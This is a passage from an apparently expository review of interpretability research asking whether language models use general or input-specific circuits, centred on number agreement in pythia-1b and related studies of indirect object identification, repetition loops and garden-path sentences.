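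The last choice affects which words the experiment can use. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that EAP and EAP-IG need a corrupted input that lines up with the clean one. If the tokenizer keeps a singular noun whole but splits its plural in two, every later word shifts by one position, and the activity at "cabinet" in one sentence has no counterpart at the same position in the other. Yao and colleagues avoid this by using only nouns and verbs that are single tokens in the singular and plural. Arora and colleagues instead match the last token of each phrase, which allows words of different lengths.

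The single-token rule mostly excludes rare words. When Bayat Makou and colleagues built their agreement sentences, they found no usable pairs of singular and plural nouns in their rarest frequency band.

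## The case for a general circuit: number agreement in one model

If a model has one general circuit for agreement, the circuit found in "The guard near the doctors" should also work in "The guard that liked the doctor", in sentences from an encyclopedia, and with nouns and verbs that weren't used to find it. Transferring activity from one of these sentences to another should also be able to change the second sentence's verb. In October 2026, Yao and colleagues reported testing these predictions on pythia-1b, and most held. Their study is the best evidence so far for a general circuit, partly because it analyzes single neurons and partly because it includes the cases where the circuit fails.

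### From plural detectors to verb forms

Yao and colleagues searched for parts of the circuit using a single template, "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun]". The subject is one of sixteen words for people, such as "guard" or "doctor", and the preposition is one of six, such as "near" or "in front of". The search used 400 minimal pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and another 192 pairs were kept for testing.

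The circuit begins with ten neurons that detect plurals at the subject's position, in layers 1 to 12 (counting from zero). One of them has an average activation of 3.6 on plural nouns and −0.1 on both singular nouns and words that aren't nouns. So this part of the circuit marks plural subjects but has no separate signal for singular ones. The older LSTM, by contrast, had one unit that stored "singular" and another that stored "plural".

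Head 7 in layer 13 (L13 H7) then carries the subject's number to the last position, where the model predicts the verb. Eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 influence the verb form there. One is active after plural subjects and nearly inactive after singular ones, and it raises the scores of "are", "were" and "have" while lowering those of "is", "was" and "has". Another does the reverse, so "singular" does have its own signal at this end of the circuit. Three of the eight neurons favour the correct verb form and the other five work against it. Disabling those five increases the model's preference for the correct verb by about a quarter. It's unclear why training would produce them.

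The circuit leaves out the first MLP block at the subject, because disabling that block badly damages the model's predictions. Yao and colleagues suspect that this block builds the representation of number and that the circuit only passes it along. If so, their evidence for generality is more about how number gets from the subject to the verb than about how the model recognises a plural noun.

### Where the 83% comes from

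On the test pairs, the average gap in log probability between the correct verb and the wrong one is 3.48, which makes the correct verb about 32 times as probable. If we change the subject in the text from singular to plural or back, the gap becomes −3.48, still counted in favour of the original verb. Yao and colleagues left the text alone and replaced only the circuit's activity with its activity on the other sentence of the pair. The gap fell to −2.29, so the model now made the wrong verb about ten times as probable as the correct one. Sufficiency compares the two changes:

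$$\frac{3.48 - (-2.29)}{3.48 - (-3.48)} = \frac{5.77}{6.96} \approx 83\%$$

Replacing the circuit's activity with its average instead left a gap of 0.76, which gives the necessity:

$$\frac{3.48 - 0.76}{3.48} \approx 78\%$$

These numbers need a comparison because intervening on enough of any model will change its output. When Yao and colleagues intervened on L13 H7 together with every MLP neuron in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons as in the circuit, necessity rose only to 83% and sufficiency only to 88%. They also left the circuit alone and gave all those other neurons their activity from randomly chosen sentences. The gap stayed at 3.54 even when the subjects of those sentences had the opposite number. Most of the circuit's effect comes from L13 H7, which on its own has a necessity of 67% and a sufficiency of 68%.

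The circuit is still only part of the mechanism, as the paper acknowledges. A second head, L15 H2, carries a weaker number signal. L13 H7 also takes number from both the subject and the preposition "near", and its link to the preposition has about half the effect of its link to the subject. Some part of the model outside the circuit must therefore have already copied the subject's number to "near".

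### New sentences and new words

Having fixed the circuit, Yao and colleagues measured it on sentences that had played no part in the search.

| Test sentences | Example | Gap | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (original) | "The guard near the doctors" | 3.48 | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | "The guard that liked the doctor" | 4.48 | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | "The guard that the doctor liked" | 4.30 | 76% | 80% |
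| No distractor | "The guard" | 6.49 | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText | "The origins of Imagism" | 4.29 | 73% | 82% |
| New subjects | "The lawyer near the doctors" | 3.69 | not reported | 82% |
| New verbs | "The guard near the doctors", then "runs" or "run" | 2.19 | not reported | 85% |

The relative clauses are the strongest evidence in this table for a general circuit. A circuit that depended on a preposition after the subject would have done badly on them, and this one did better on subject relative clauses than on the sentences used to find it. The test could have been harder, though. The distractor in both kinds of relative clause is always singular, so the model never has to ignore a plural noun to choose a singular verb. The prepositional sentences do include that case.

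The circuit controls about the same share of the model's preference when the sentences use new words. The thirteen new subjects are again words for people, but the 36 new verb pairs range from "eats" to "means". The preference itself is weaker for these verbs (a gap of 2.19), probably because most of them are less likely continuations than "is" or "has". All the new nouns and verbs are single tokens, so the result doesn't extend to words that the tokenizer splits. Separate studies examine whether common and rare words yield the same circuit.

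Yao and colleagues took 80 sentences, half with plural subjects, from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and wrote the opposite-number version of each by hand. These sentences have abstract subjects ("origins", "influence", "rate") and distractors of very different lengths, including "the German, Austrian and Ottoman advance". But all 80 begin with "The", and in nearly all of them a prepositional phrase follows the subject noun. They are good evidence that the circuit works outside invented sentences about guards and doctors, though they add little variety of structure.

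Small changes to the template mostly left the circuit working too. Sufficiency stayed between 81% and 88% when an adjective preceded either noun, when two adjectives lengthened the distractor, or when the sentence opened with a word like "Apparently". The most informative change was adding an opening phrase such as "At the office", which gave a sufficiency of 85%. In "At the office, the guards near the doctor", the first noun is singular and the subject is plural, so a mechanism that copied the number of the first noun would produce "is". Both sentences in a pair have the same opening phrase and distractor, so any number the circuit carries must come from the subject.

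### Moving activity between kinds of sentence

All the results so far concern pairs from the same template. They show that the same parts matter in each kind of sentence, but those parts could still encode number differently in each. If high activation in a neuron meant "plural" before a prepositional phrase and "singular" before a relative clause, overlap, necessity and sufficiency could all still be high. Swapping activations from one kind of sentence into the other would expose the difference, because the verb would change the wrong way.

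Yao and colleagues made these swaps by taking the circuit's activity from a donor sentence and inserting it into a sentence whose subject had the opposite number. They then measured sufficiency again. They paired the sentences at random, so the subject noun usually differed as well. For example, a sentence about a guard might receive activity from one about teachers. This makes it hard to attribute a success to a code for particular nouns.

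| Receiving sentence | Donor with prepositional phrase | Donor with subject relative clause | Donor without distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 84% | 97% | 59% |
| Subject relative clause | 78% | 89% | 58% |
| Object relative clause | 72% | 82% | 53% |
| No distractor | 85% | 93% | 78% |

Activity from sentences with a subject relative clause controlled the verb after a prepositional phrase more strongly than activity from other prepositional sentences did (97% against 84%). The figure for sentences with an object relative clause was 95%. The number signal is probably larger in sentences with relative clauses, since the model favors the correct verb more strongly there even without a transplant. Either way, a plural signal from one of these constructions works as a plural signal in the others, which is the third sense of "general", that the information is interchangeable.

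This evidence is a little weaker because the swap moved the whole circuit at once, including the eight neurons in the last two layers. Activity in those layers may represent "favour *are*" rather than "the subject is plural", and it would be less surprising if a preference for "are" worked the same way across constructions. Swapping only the output of L13 H7 between constructions, or only the activity of the ten neurons at the subject, would show how early in the model the common code begins.

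### One direction inside the head

The output of L13 H7 is a vector of 256 numbers, which could encode much more than the subject's number. Yao and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for a single direction in this space that accounted for the head's effect on agreement. Swapping only the part of the output along that direction gave a sufficiency of 71%, slightly more than swapping all of it (68%). Swapping only the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect, and if anything slightly strengthened the original preference (−3%).

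The model probably uses this direction normally, although a trained direction can sometimes force a model's output without the model otherwise using it. Replacing the activity along the direction with its average removed 71% of the gap, even though the training didn't aim at this, so the model does rely on the direction. If the head also carried number some other way, the remaining 255 dimensions should have had some effect.

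So in these sentences the head sends something close to a single value, high or low depending on whether the subject is plural. This fits a general circuit, since such a simple signal can carry little detail about the particular noun or sentence. But the search and the test both used prepositional sentences. The paper doesn't report whether the same direction carries grammatical number after relative clauses, although the swaps between constructions make it likely.

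### Where the circuit fails

Sufficiency drops from 83% to 42% when an adverb comes before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The model itself still handles these sentences well, with a gap of 3.70, slightly larger than without the adverb. Finlayson and colleagues found the same in GPT-2, where adverbs strengthened the preference for the correct verb form, perhaps because an adverb signals that a verb is coming. But when Yao and colleagues swapped the circuit's activity in the adverb sentences, the gap only fell to 0.56. The model still preferred the original verb, so much of the information about the subject's number must have reached the prediction by another route.

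The paper suggests that the eight late neurons may be specific to predictions made right after a noun phrase. The last token in the original template is always a noun, but adding "often" makes it an adverb. A neuron that responds to the combination of a noun at the current position and a plural subject would then no longer be active. Other neurons could favour the right verb form instead, and the rest of the circuit could be as general as before.

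This probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The swap also replaced the output of L13 H7, and any neurons that took over in layers 14 and 15 would receive that replaced output. Swapping the head alone gives 68% in the original sentences. If only the late neurons differed, we would expect about 68% with the adverb too, but the result is 42%. So the head probably carries less of the number signal when the last token is an adverb.

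There are at least two ways that could happen, and the paper tests neither. A different head might bring the number from the subject, for instance L15 H2, which is already a secondary channel. Or the number might arrive in two steps. The model has already brought the subject's number to "doctors", where a verb could have come next, and heads in later layers could copy it from there when the model reaches "often". The swap left the circuit's head and late neurons at "doctors" untouched, so the original number would survive. Measuring the subject neurons, the head and the late neurons separately in adverb sentences would largely settle this. Yao and colleagues propose doing part of that experiment by holding the earlier parts of the circuit constant and searching for the missing late neurons.

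In an LSTM, by contrast, the same units mattered with or without an adverb before the verb. When Lakretz and colleagues disabled the unit that stores the number of plural subjects, accuracy on sentences like "the boys near the car kindly greet" fell from 99% to 64%. Disabling the singular unit lowered accuracy on the corresponding singular sentences from 91% to 54%. The difference may have to do with architecture. An LSTM has to keep the subject's number in memory until it reaches the verb, whereas a transformer can look it up again at each position and need not do so the same way after an adverb as after a noun.

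The other failure is in transfer from the simplest sentences, where nothing separates subject and verb. The circuit works reasonably well within this template (67% necessity, 78% sufficiency), and activity swapped in from the other constructions controls the verb at 85% or more. But swapping activity from "The guards" into longer sentences achieves only 53–59%, even though the model's preference for the correct verb is by far the strongest in the short ones.

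Yao and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the different structure of these sentences. A plausible reason is that the subject in "The guard" is also the last token, so no head has to move its number to another position, and the late layers can use it directly from the residual stream. L13 H7 may then add only a weak copy of that signal, which would make a poor donor. That would fit the older results from GPT-2 and the LSTM, in which adjacent subjects and verbs had their own mechanism, although the separation in pythia-1b is clearly less complete. If the explanation is right, the head's output for "The guards" should have the same direction as in longer sentences but be smaller. The paper doesn't report that measurement.

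### How the circuit formed

Pythia's developers released copies of each model saved throughout its 143,000 steps of training. Yao and colleagues used these to track agreement from the start of training in pythia-1b and in ten versions of the smaller pythia-410m that differ only in their random seed. At step 512, every model favored singular verbs whatever the subject. By step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, pythia-1b chose the correct verb in both sentences of a pair 99% of the time, and the median for the smaller models was 97%. Performance then stayed roughly level, slipping slightly. Pythia-1b finished at 95%, and its errors were in sentences where the distractor's number differs from the subject's.

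Much changed inside pythia-1b after step 2,000. The table shows how many neurons at the subject are needed to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. It also gives a score for each of three heads, which is the lower of the head's necessity and sufficiency.

| Training step | Neurons needed | L15 H7 | L15 H2 | L13 H7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
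| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The circuit loses neurons over training, mostly before step 18,000, and those that remain are largely a subset of the earlier ones. All 21 neurons at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000. Meanwhile, L13 H7, which hardly mattered when the model learned agreement, gradually replaces L15 H7 as the dominant head, and neurons that used to act through L15 H7 come to act through L13 H7. Because L13 H7 is two layers earlier, two more layers of neurons can process the number before the output, and all eight late neurons of the final circuit are in those two layers.

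This wasn't peculiar to one training run. In six of the ten smaller models, the leading head changed between step 2,000 and the end of training, and the set of the top three heads changed in all ten. The new leading head was in an earlier layer in three models, a later layer in two, and the same layer in one. The number of neurons usually fell, from 462 to 6 in one model, though in some it crept up again late in training.

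The most striking case is a model in which earlier work had already noted a sudden spike in training loss. At step 50,000, this model needed 12 neurons at the subject to reach 50%. By the end of training it needed 30, none of them among the original 12. According to Yao and colleagues, the setback affected only the mechanism and left the model's agreement behaviour intact. Testing the model on agreement before and after would therefore not have revealed the change.

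Earlier work with coarser tools had suggested the same thing. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) extracted circuits of heads and MLP blocks from Pythia models throughout training, for agreement and three other tasks. Late in training, heads often lost a function while others took it up, with no visible effect on performance. The paper's best-known finding is that the underlying algorithm stays the same while the parts change, but Tigges and colleagues checked this only on the task with John, Mary and the drink, not on agreement.

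Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied pythia-1b with a different method, which learns one set of features for several stages of training and estimates how much each feature matters at each stage. The model's agreement accuracy passed 90% by about four billion tokens (step 2,000), but the features that mattered for agreement kept changing long afterward. Detectors for particular word endings faded, and detectors for broader groups, such as plural nouns for people, became more important. Human annotators labeled the features, which all come from one middle layer, so this is weaker evidence than Yao and colleagues' interventions, but it supports the same main point.

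Stable behaviour, then, is no evidence of a fixed circuit. Developers often train a model further after releasing it, so a circuit mapped before that training may no longer be the one in use. A circuit can also be general across sentences without being permanent.

Nobody knows whether the circuit became more general as it shrank, because Yao and colleagues tested it on other constructions only in the finished model. The 555 neurons of step 2,000 might have transferred just as well as the final 18. Yao and colleagues note the resemblance to "grokking", in which a small network first memorises its training examples and later replaces this with a compact solution that works on new ones. They suggest that the early, diffuse circuit served as a scaffold for the later one. Results from a different model, OLMo-2-1B, also give some reason for caution. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us? (2026)* followed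 that model's circuits for tasks such as addition and multiple-choice questions through training. It found that reuse of the same components within a task was highest early on and then declined, which is the opposite of what we'd expect if circuits generally became more uniform with training.

### How far one network can carry the argument

Yao and colleagues assembled the full circuit for only one training run of one model. For the ten smaller models, they tracked the important heads and neurons but didn't assemble complete circuits or test them on other constructions. These models also ended up with different leading heads at different depths, so the location of the parts isn't a general feature of agreement in Pythia.

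They also chose some of the parts by hand. They ranked neurons with a gradient-based score, added a few found with other methods, and removed the three least important of the resulting 21 candidates. The selection used only prepositional sentences, so it shouldn't have inflated the results on relative clauses or WikiText. But it makes the work harder to repeat on another model, and they say there may well be better or smaller circuits. A pool of 1,024 neurons, with the relevant heads, reached about 98% on both measures, so many minor contributors probably account for the part of the preference that the small circuit misses.

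Pythia-1b is tiny by current standards, but larger models can also have small agreement circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, applied the same neuron-ranking method to Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight times as many parameters. About 100 neurons were enough to control agreement, and about 200 reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly. However, they extracted a separate circuit for each of four sentence types and didn't test whether the neurons from one type would work on another. Of these models, only pythia-1b is therefore known to have a neuron-level agreement circuit from one English construction that also controls the verb in others.

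## The case that circuits depend on the input

Yao and colleagues tested a circuit on new kinds of sentence, but few other studies do. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers usually analyse a circuit only in the prompt format they extracted it from. The extraction gives no reason to expect the circuit to work in other formats, and in the worst case each format needs its own circuit.

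### A circuit belongs to a dataset

The argument is easiest to see in a formal definition. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, defines a task as a probability distribution $D$ over pairs of inputs $x$ and correct outputs $y$. Each edge $e$ of the model $M$ then gets a score:

$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x),\, y) - L(M(x),\, y)\big]$$

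$M_{\{e\}}$ is the model with edge $e$ disabled and $L$ is a measure of performance, so $c(e)$ is the average change in performance when we disable the edge. The researcher chooses $D$, $L$ and the method of disabling, and all three affect the circuit.

The choice of $D$ matters most here. Suppose the dataset mixes several kinds of sentence, and kind $s$ makes up a share $p_s$ of it. The score is an average, so

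$$c(e) = \sum_s p_s\, c_s(e)$$

where $c_s(e)$ is the edge's score on sentences of kind $s$ alone. To take an invented case, suppose that disabling edge A shrinks the gap between "are" and "is" by 4 after a prepositional phrase and has no effect after a relative clause. Edge B does the reverse, and we keep every edge with an effect above 1. If 90% of our sentences have prepositional phrases, A scores 3.6 and B scores 0.4, so "the agreement circuit" contains A and not B. If 90% have relative clauses, it contains B and not A. The model hasn't changed, and neither has the rule of grammar.

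This argument shows that extracting a circuit can't establish that it is general, but not that circuits are specific to their inputs. If the scores $c_s$ are the same for every kind of sentence, the proportions make no difference, and a circuit from one template is the circuit for all of them. So the burden of proof is on anyone who writes "the agreement circuit", and Yao and colleagues provided much of the evidence needed for one model.

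A circuit named after a dataset can also be more general than its name suggests. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) examined a circuit in GPT-2 Medium named after one task and found that part of it was a more generic procedure for copying an item from a list of options. To support the view that circuits depend on the input, we need cases in which the model does the same job in different ways.

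### The same head with different inputs

The best-studied case is indirect object identification, the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced this ability to a set of attention heads in GPT-2 small. In the accepted description, the circuit finds the names, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. The task mainly requires tracking repeated names, so it is not a test of syntax.

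Franco and colleagues avoided the problem of averages by tracing a separate circuit for every prompt. Their method looks for what makes a head attend where it does. If a head at position $d$ attends to position $s$, its score for that pair before softmax is

$$x_d^\top\, \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k (x_d^\top u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^\top x_s)$$

where $\Omega$ is a matrix fixed in training, and the right-hand side splits it into separate channels (its singular value decomposition). A signal is what one earlier component writes into one channel. Franco and colleagues remove signals, starting with those that contribute most, until the head's attention to $s$ falls below a threshold. They count the removed signals as the causes of the head's attention, and then repeat the procedure for the heads that sent them.

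One study traced circuits for prompts with 15 different wordings and both orders of the two names, then grouped the circuits by how much they overlapped. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clearly separate groups according to the order of the names, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they fell into more and smaller groups according to the wording.

In GPT-2, head 9 in layer 9 copies the answer to the output whether the answer is the first or second name in the prompt, but the signals it receives at the last position are very different in the two cases. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name, "Kelly". Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair". Another head writes a matching signal at "to", and the match directs head 9 to "Kelly". In "While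 Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer is the first name, "Justin", so that signal would pick out the wrong name. Head 9 instead relies on vaguer cues about parallel and repeated structure.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) found subtle differences between GPT-2's circuits for the two orders of the names, even though the heads involved closely matched those in the original circuit. If GPT-2 simply discarded the repeated name, the order shouldn't matter.

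The evidence is limited, partly because many signals are the same in both groups. A language model also wrote the descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of those for GPT-2 fitted their signal significantly better than random text, so Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive. As with their results across languages, the method explains only what steers a head, and head 9 copies a name whatever steers it. The study does undermine the assumption that a model is doing the same thing whenever the same heads are active.

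### A circuit on prompts it should fail

Nainani and colleagues had tested the same GPT-2 circuit in 2024 and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They wrote prompts on which the three-step procedure should fail, for example by adding the sentence "Mary was happy" just before "John gave a drink to". Both names now occur twice, so discarding repeated names leaves no answer. In a harder version, "Mary" occurs three times.

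| Prompt | Full model's gap | Original circuit's gap | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The gap is the difference in log probability between the right name and the wrong one. GPT-2 still gives "Mary" the higher probability in both versions, though the gap is smaller. The circuit alone hardly gets worse, and on the hardest prompts its gap is more than twice the full model's.

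Nainani and colleagues traced this apparent success of a general circuit to the way they had run the test. To run a circuit alone, researchers replace the activity on every other path with an average. In the original circuit, only the second "John" has a path to the heads that detect repeated names, so after the averaging those heads can't detect that "Mary" is repeated too. The circuit therefore gets the right answer for a reason that doesn't apply to the full model, where several of these heads attend about equally to both repeated names.

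They then searched for new circuits on the new prompts. These circuits contained all 26 heads of the original circuit, in the same roles, and all 110 of its edges. They needed only 10 extra edges when "Mary" occurs twice and 20 when it occurs three times, all carrying information about the repeated "Mary". With these additions, the circuits reproduced about 77% of the model's preference.

This is a good reply to the claim that a new format needs a new circuit, because GPT-2 reused every part of the original circuit, and the change was small and easy to understand. But it doesn't justify treating a circuit found in one format as an explanation of the model's behaviour in another. Anyone relying only on the original circuit would have greatly overestimated GPT-2's confidence on the new prompts, and the three-step description alone would have led them to expect GPT-2 to fail.

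The result is also compatible with that of Franco and colleagues, since the same heads and edges can carry different signals. Nainani and colleagues themselves found that GPT-2 did better when "Mary" came before "John", apparently because one early head mostly attends to whichever name came first.

The same doubt doesn't apply to the agreement results from pythia-1b. Yao and colleagues measured the circuit's sufficiency by changing its activity and leaving the rest of the model intact, so the other parts could still counteract the circuit if they carried different information.

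### The same output from different prompts

In indirect object identification, the two kinds of prompt have different answers in different places. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) instead holds the output constant by studying loops, in which a model produces the same words over and over. This isn't a test of syntax either, but it shows how little we can infer about a model's circuits from identical behaviour.

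Researchers gave Pythia-1.4b the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences and let it continue, always taking the most probable next token. It fell into a loop 82% of the time. For each loop, they then built a second prompt containing only the looped text, written twice. The model continued this prompt with the same loop, as if following an example.

The model was confident from the first repetition after the natural prompts, but after the copied ones its confidence started low and rose sharply around the second repetition. Mahaut and Franzon also estimated how strongly each attention head favoured the token that continues the loop over the most likely token that would break it. Two heads favoured the loop in both conditions, although after natural prompts they became fully active only once the text had repeated twice. Another head favoured the loop after natural prompts but opposed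 it after copied ones, and a fourth was active only after copied prompts.

The loops also behaved differently when the model sampled its next token at random from the more likely candidates. Once a copied prompt contained several repetitions, the model kept producing the same text. After a natural prompt with as many repetitions, it usually still looped, but often with different words.

Mahaut and Franzon conclude that at least partly independent mechanisms produce the same loops. Their evidence on attention heads is weaker than their evidence on sampling, because they didn't disable any heads to test whether the output depends on them. They also found a shared mechanism, and in the much smaller Pythia-70m the same two heads dominated in both conditions. But if we had compared only the outputs, we would have assumed a single mechanism. A model that produces "are" after every plural subject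 could likewise be using more than one mechanism.

### Syntactic features next to word detectors

Hanna and Mueller (2025), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied syntax itself, using garden-path sentences, which seem to have one structure and turn out to have another. If a sentence begins "After the politician signed the bill" and a comma follows, "the bill" is the object of "signed". If the next word is "was", "the bill" is the subject of a new clause, and the sentence doesn't say what the politician signed. "The guitarist knew the song" is ambiguous in a similar way, since it could end there or continue with "was too long".

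Hanna and Mueller used sparse autoencoders to look for the causes of Pythia-70m's preference. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set (32,768 in this case), which are usually easier to interpret than neurons. They kept the features that most affected the choice between the two continuations and labelled them by hand. There were 65 such features for sentences like the first and 155 for sentences like the second.

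In the upper layers, many features tracked sentence structure. Some were active on subjects, some on objects, and some wherever a subordinate clause could end. Hanna and Mueller confirmed that the model uses these features. At "bill", they turned the subject features up, turned the object features off, and adjusted the features for clause endings to match. The model then preferred "was" to the comma. Changing the same number of random features had no effect.

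Most of the features were much cruder. They detected single words and came from the embeddings or the first layers. One was active only on the word "the", which fits both readings equally well, but it still affected which reading the model preferred. Many influential features were active before the model reached any word relevant to the choice. So the preference between two structures depends partly on facts about the words that are unrelated to structure, as we would expect if circuits depend on the input.

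One result is evidence against this view. Hanna and Mueller found the features using 24 sentences of each type. When they repeated the intervention on a larger collection, with almost 8,000 of each type, it again reversed the model's preference. The word detectors may vary from sentence to sentence, but the structural features are clearly not specific to the few examples used to find them.

Features for both readings were active at the same time. On average, more than half of the features in each group were active, so the model doesn't commit to one structure and drop the other. But what happens when a later word rules one of them out? Psychologists distinguish between two things people might do, repairing the structure they have built and analysing the sentence again.

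Hanna and Mueller tested this by asking a larger model, Gemma-2-2b, questions about the sentences. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", for example, the right answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no, because someone else fed the boy. The model answered 71% and 83% of such questions correctly for the two types of sentence above. If it were repairing its first analysis, the features that had affected its reading should also affect its answers. The overlap between the two sets of features was 0.2% for one type and zero for the other, and manipulating the original features barely changed the answers. The model didn't seem to build a new analysis either. The features that mattered most for the answers had little to do with syntax, and some promoted "yes" after phrases like "Of course".

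The near-zero overlap probably exaggerates the separation. The Gemma circuits for the ambiguous sentences reproduced only 7% and 23% of the model's preference, so they lacked many features that might have been shared. The failed manipulation is better evidence of separation, but answering a question is a different task from predicting the next word, and a circuit could be general across sentences without helping to answer questions about them. The result counts against the broader idea that a model works out the structure of a sentence once and then uses it for everything.

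### A verb circuit that keeps growing

If a circuit is general, it shouldn't need many more parts when the sentence gets slightly harder. Africa (2025), in *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, measured this in GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. The study began with the simplest case, a singular name followed by a verb. It disabled all heads outside the circuit, then added heads one at a time for as long as accuracy improved, starting from those with the largest effects. It then added more heads for each harder setting.

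| Setting | Example, with right and wrong verb | Heads | Circuit accuracy | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | "Alice": walks, walk | 12 | 65% | 70% |
| Pronoun | "She": walks, walk | 22 | 57% | 88% |
| Plural | "Alice and Bob": walk, walks | 23 | 53% | 88% |
| Negation | "Alice does not": walk, walks | 29 | 53% | 91% |
| Past tense | "Alice": walked, walk | 55 | 63% | 86% |
| Opening word | "Surprisingly, Alice": walks, walked | 82 | 78% | 91% |
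| Irregular verb | "Alice": eats, eat | 97 | 82% | 93% |
| All combined | various | 125 | 80% | 100% |

At face value, this is strong evidence against a compact general circuit. Adding "Surprisingly" multiplies the number of heads in the circuit by seven, and covering the full range of inputs requires most of the model. Only a small common core of five heads, three in the last layer and two in the first, mattered in every setting.

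These numbers don't support so strong a conclusion, though. The circuits for plurals, pronouns and negation do little better than guessing, which would give 50%, so we can learn little from their sizes. Africa advises scepticism about these cases, because a search that adds one head at a time can miss heads that help only in combination. The search also ignored the MLP blocks, which contain much of the agreement circuit in pythia-1b, and it never removed heads, so the circuits could not get smaller.

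The choice of verbs is also a problem. After "Alice does not", the verb is "walk" because of "does", regardless of the subject's number. The settings for past tense and opening words contrast "walks" or "walk" with "walked", which is a difference in tense. These settings therefore change the task as well as the input, and a different task should have a different circuit. "Eats" is regular in the present tense, so it is hard to see why it should need 85 more heads than "walks".

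Yao and colleagues' results for pythia-1b suggest that much of the growth comes from the method. Their circuit kept working after openings like "Apparently", and the contrast between singular and plural didn't change. Because the models differ, these results cast doubt on the claim that one opening word requires 70 extra heads but don't refute it.

### What 140 papers reported

The wider literature can't settle the matter either. Of the 337 studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed, 140 examined the model's components or its training. In about 111 of these (79%), researchers reported clear evidence that the model had syntactic knowledge. The other 29 or so had mixed or negative results. Graichen and colleagues warn that journals and conferences tend to favour positive findings, which may have raised the 79% figure.

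A high rate of positive findings isn't evidence for general circuits, because a study could count as positive after finding syntactic knowledge in a single type of sentence. Hanna and Mueller found real syntactic features that worked alongside irrelevant ones, a detail that a positive verdict can leave out. The 140 papers also used more than 80 methods. Graichen and colleagues didn't try to summarize the mechanisms because, when they sorted the papers by method and grammatical phenomenon, the groups were too small and too varied to compare.

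The review is more critical about models' reliance on surface patterns. Earlier surveys had noted that models use shallow cues, are sensitive to word choice and struggle with rare constructions. Graichen and colleagues add that accuracy on agreement and some other phenomena often drops with rare or invented words, and they list as an open question when and how models fall back on surface patterns. Studies of filler-gap dependencies raise the same concern. We can't tell from a drop in accuracy whether the model has switched to another circuit or is using the same one with a weaker signal.

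They also found that models that do well on one grammatical phenomenon tend to do well on the others, and suggest that this reflects a general syntactic ability. But this is a correlation across models, and a larger model trained on more text could do better on all of them because it has more special-purpose circuits.

### Measuring how much a circuit varies

Instead of asking whether a model has one circuit or many, Sun measures how much its circuit changes from one kind of input to another. The method divides a task into subtasks, computes the score $c_s(e)$ of every edge for each subtask $s$, and ranks the edges by score. The similarity $K(c_s, c_{s'})$ of two circuits is the correlation between their rankings (Spearman's $\rho$), which is 1 if the rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. A model is $\varepsilon$-circuit stable if

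$$\inf_{\mathcal{S} \in \mathbb{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{s,s' \sim \mathcal{S}}\big[K(c_s, c_{s'})\big] > \varepsilon$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is one way of dividing up the task, and $\mathbb{P}$ is the collection of divisions under study. The average similarity between subtasks must exceed $\varepsilon$ even for the division that makes the circuits look least alike. This average gives common subtasks more weight than rare ones. Because the method uses every edge's score, it needs no cutoff for deciding which edges belong to the circuit.

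Sun proposes that a model with a stable circuit should generalise well, and that instability should reveal where it will fail. The main test was addition in Gemma-2-2b, with 64 subtasks, one for each combination of digit lengths from one to eight in the two numbers. If we treat circuits with a correlation of at least 0.6 as equivalent, the subtasks fall into roughly five families. Problems with a longer first number are in a different family from those with a longer second number. But $a + b$ equals $b + a$, so a model that had fully learned addition would not need to treat these differently. Gemma's accuracy was uneven in the same way, and swapping the two numbers sometimes changed it by more than 20 percentage points.

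The number of families depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.4 there is only one, and most families appear between 0.58 and 0.79. We therefore can't say whether Gemma-2-2b has one addition circuit or several without first choosing a threshold, and the same would be true for agreement.

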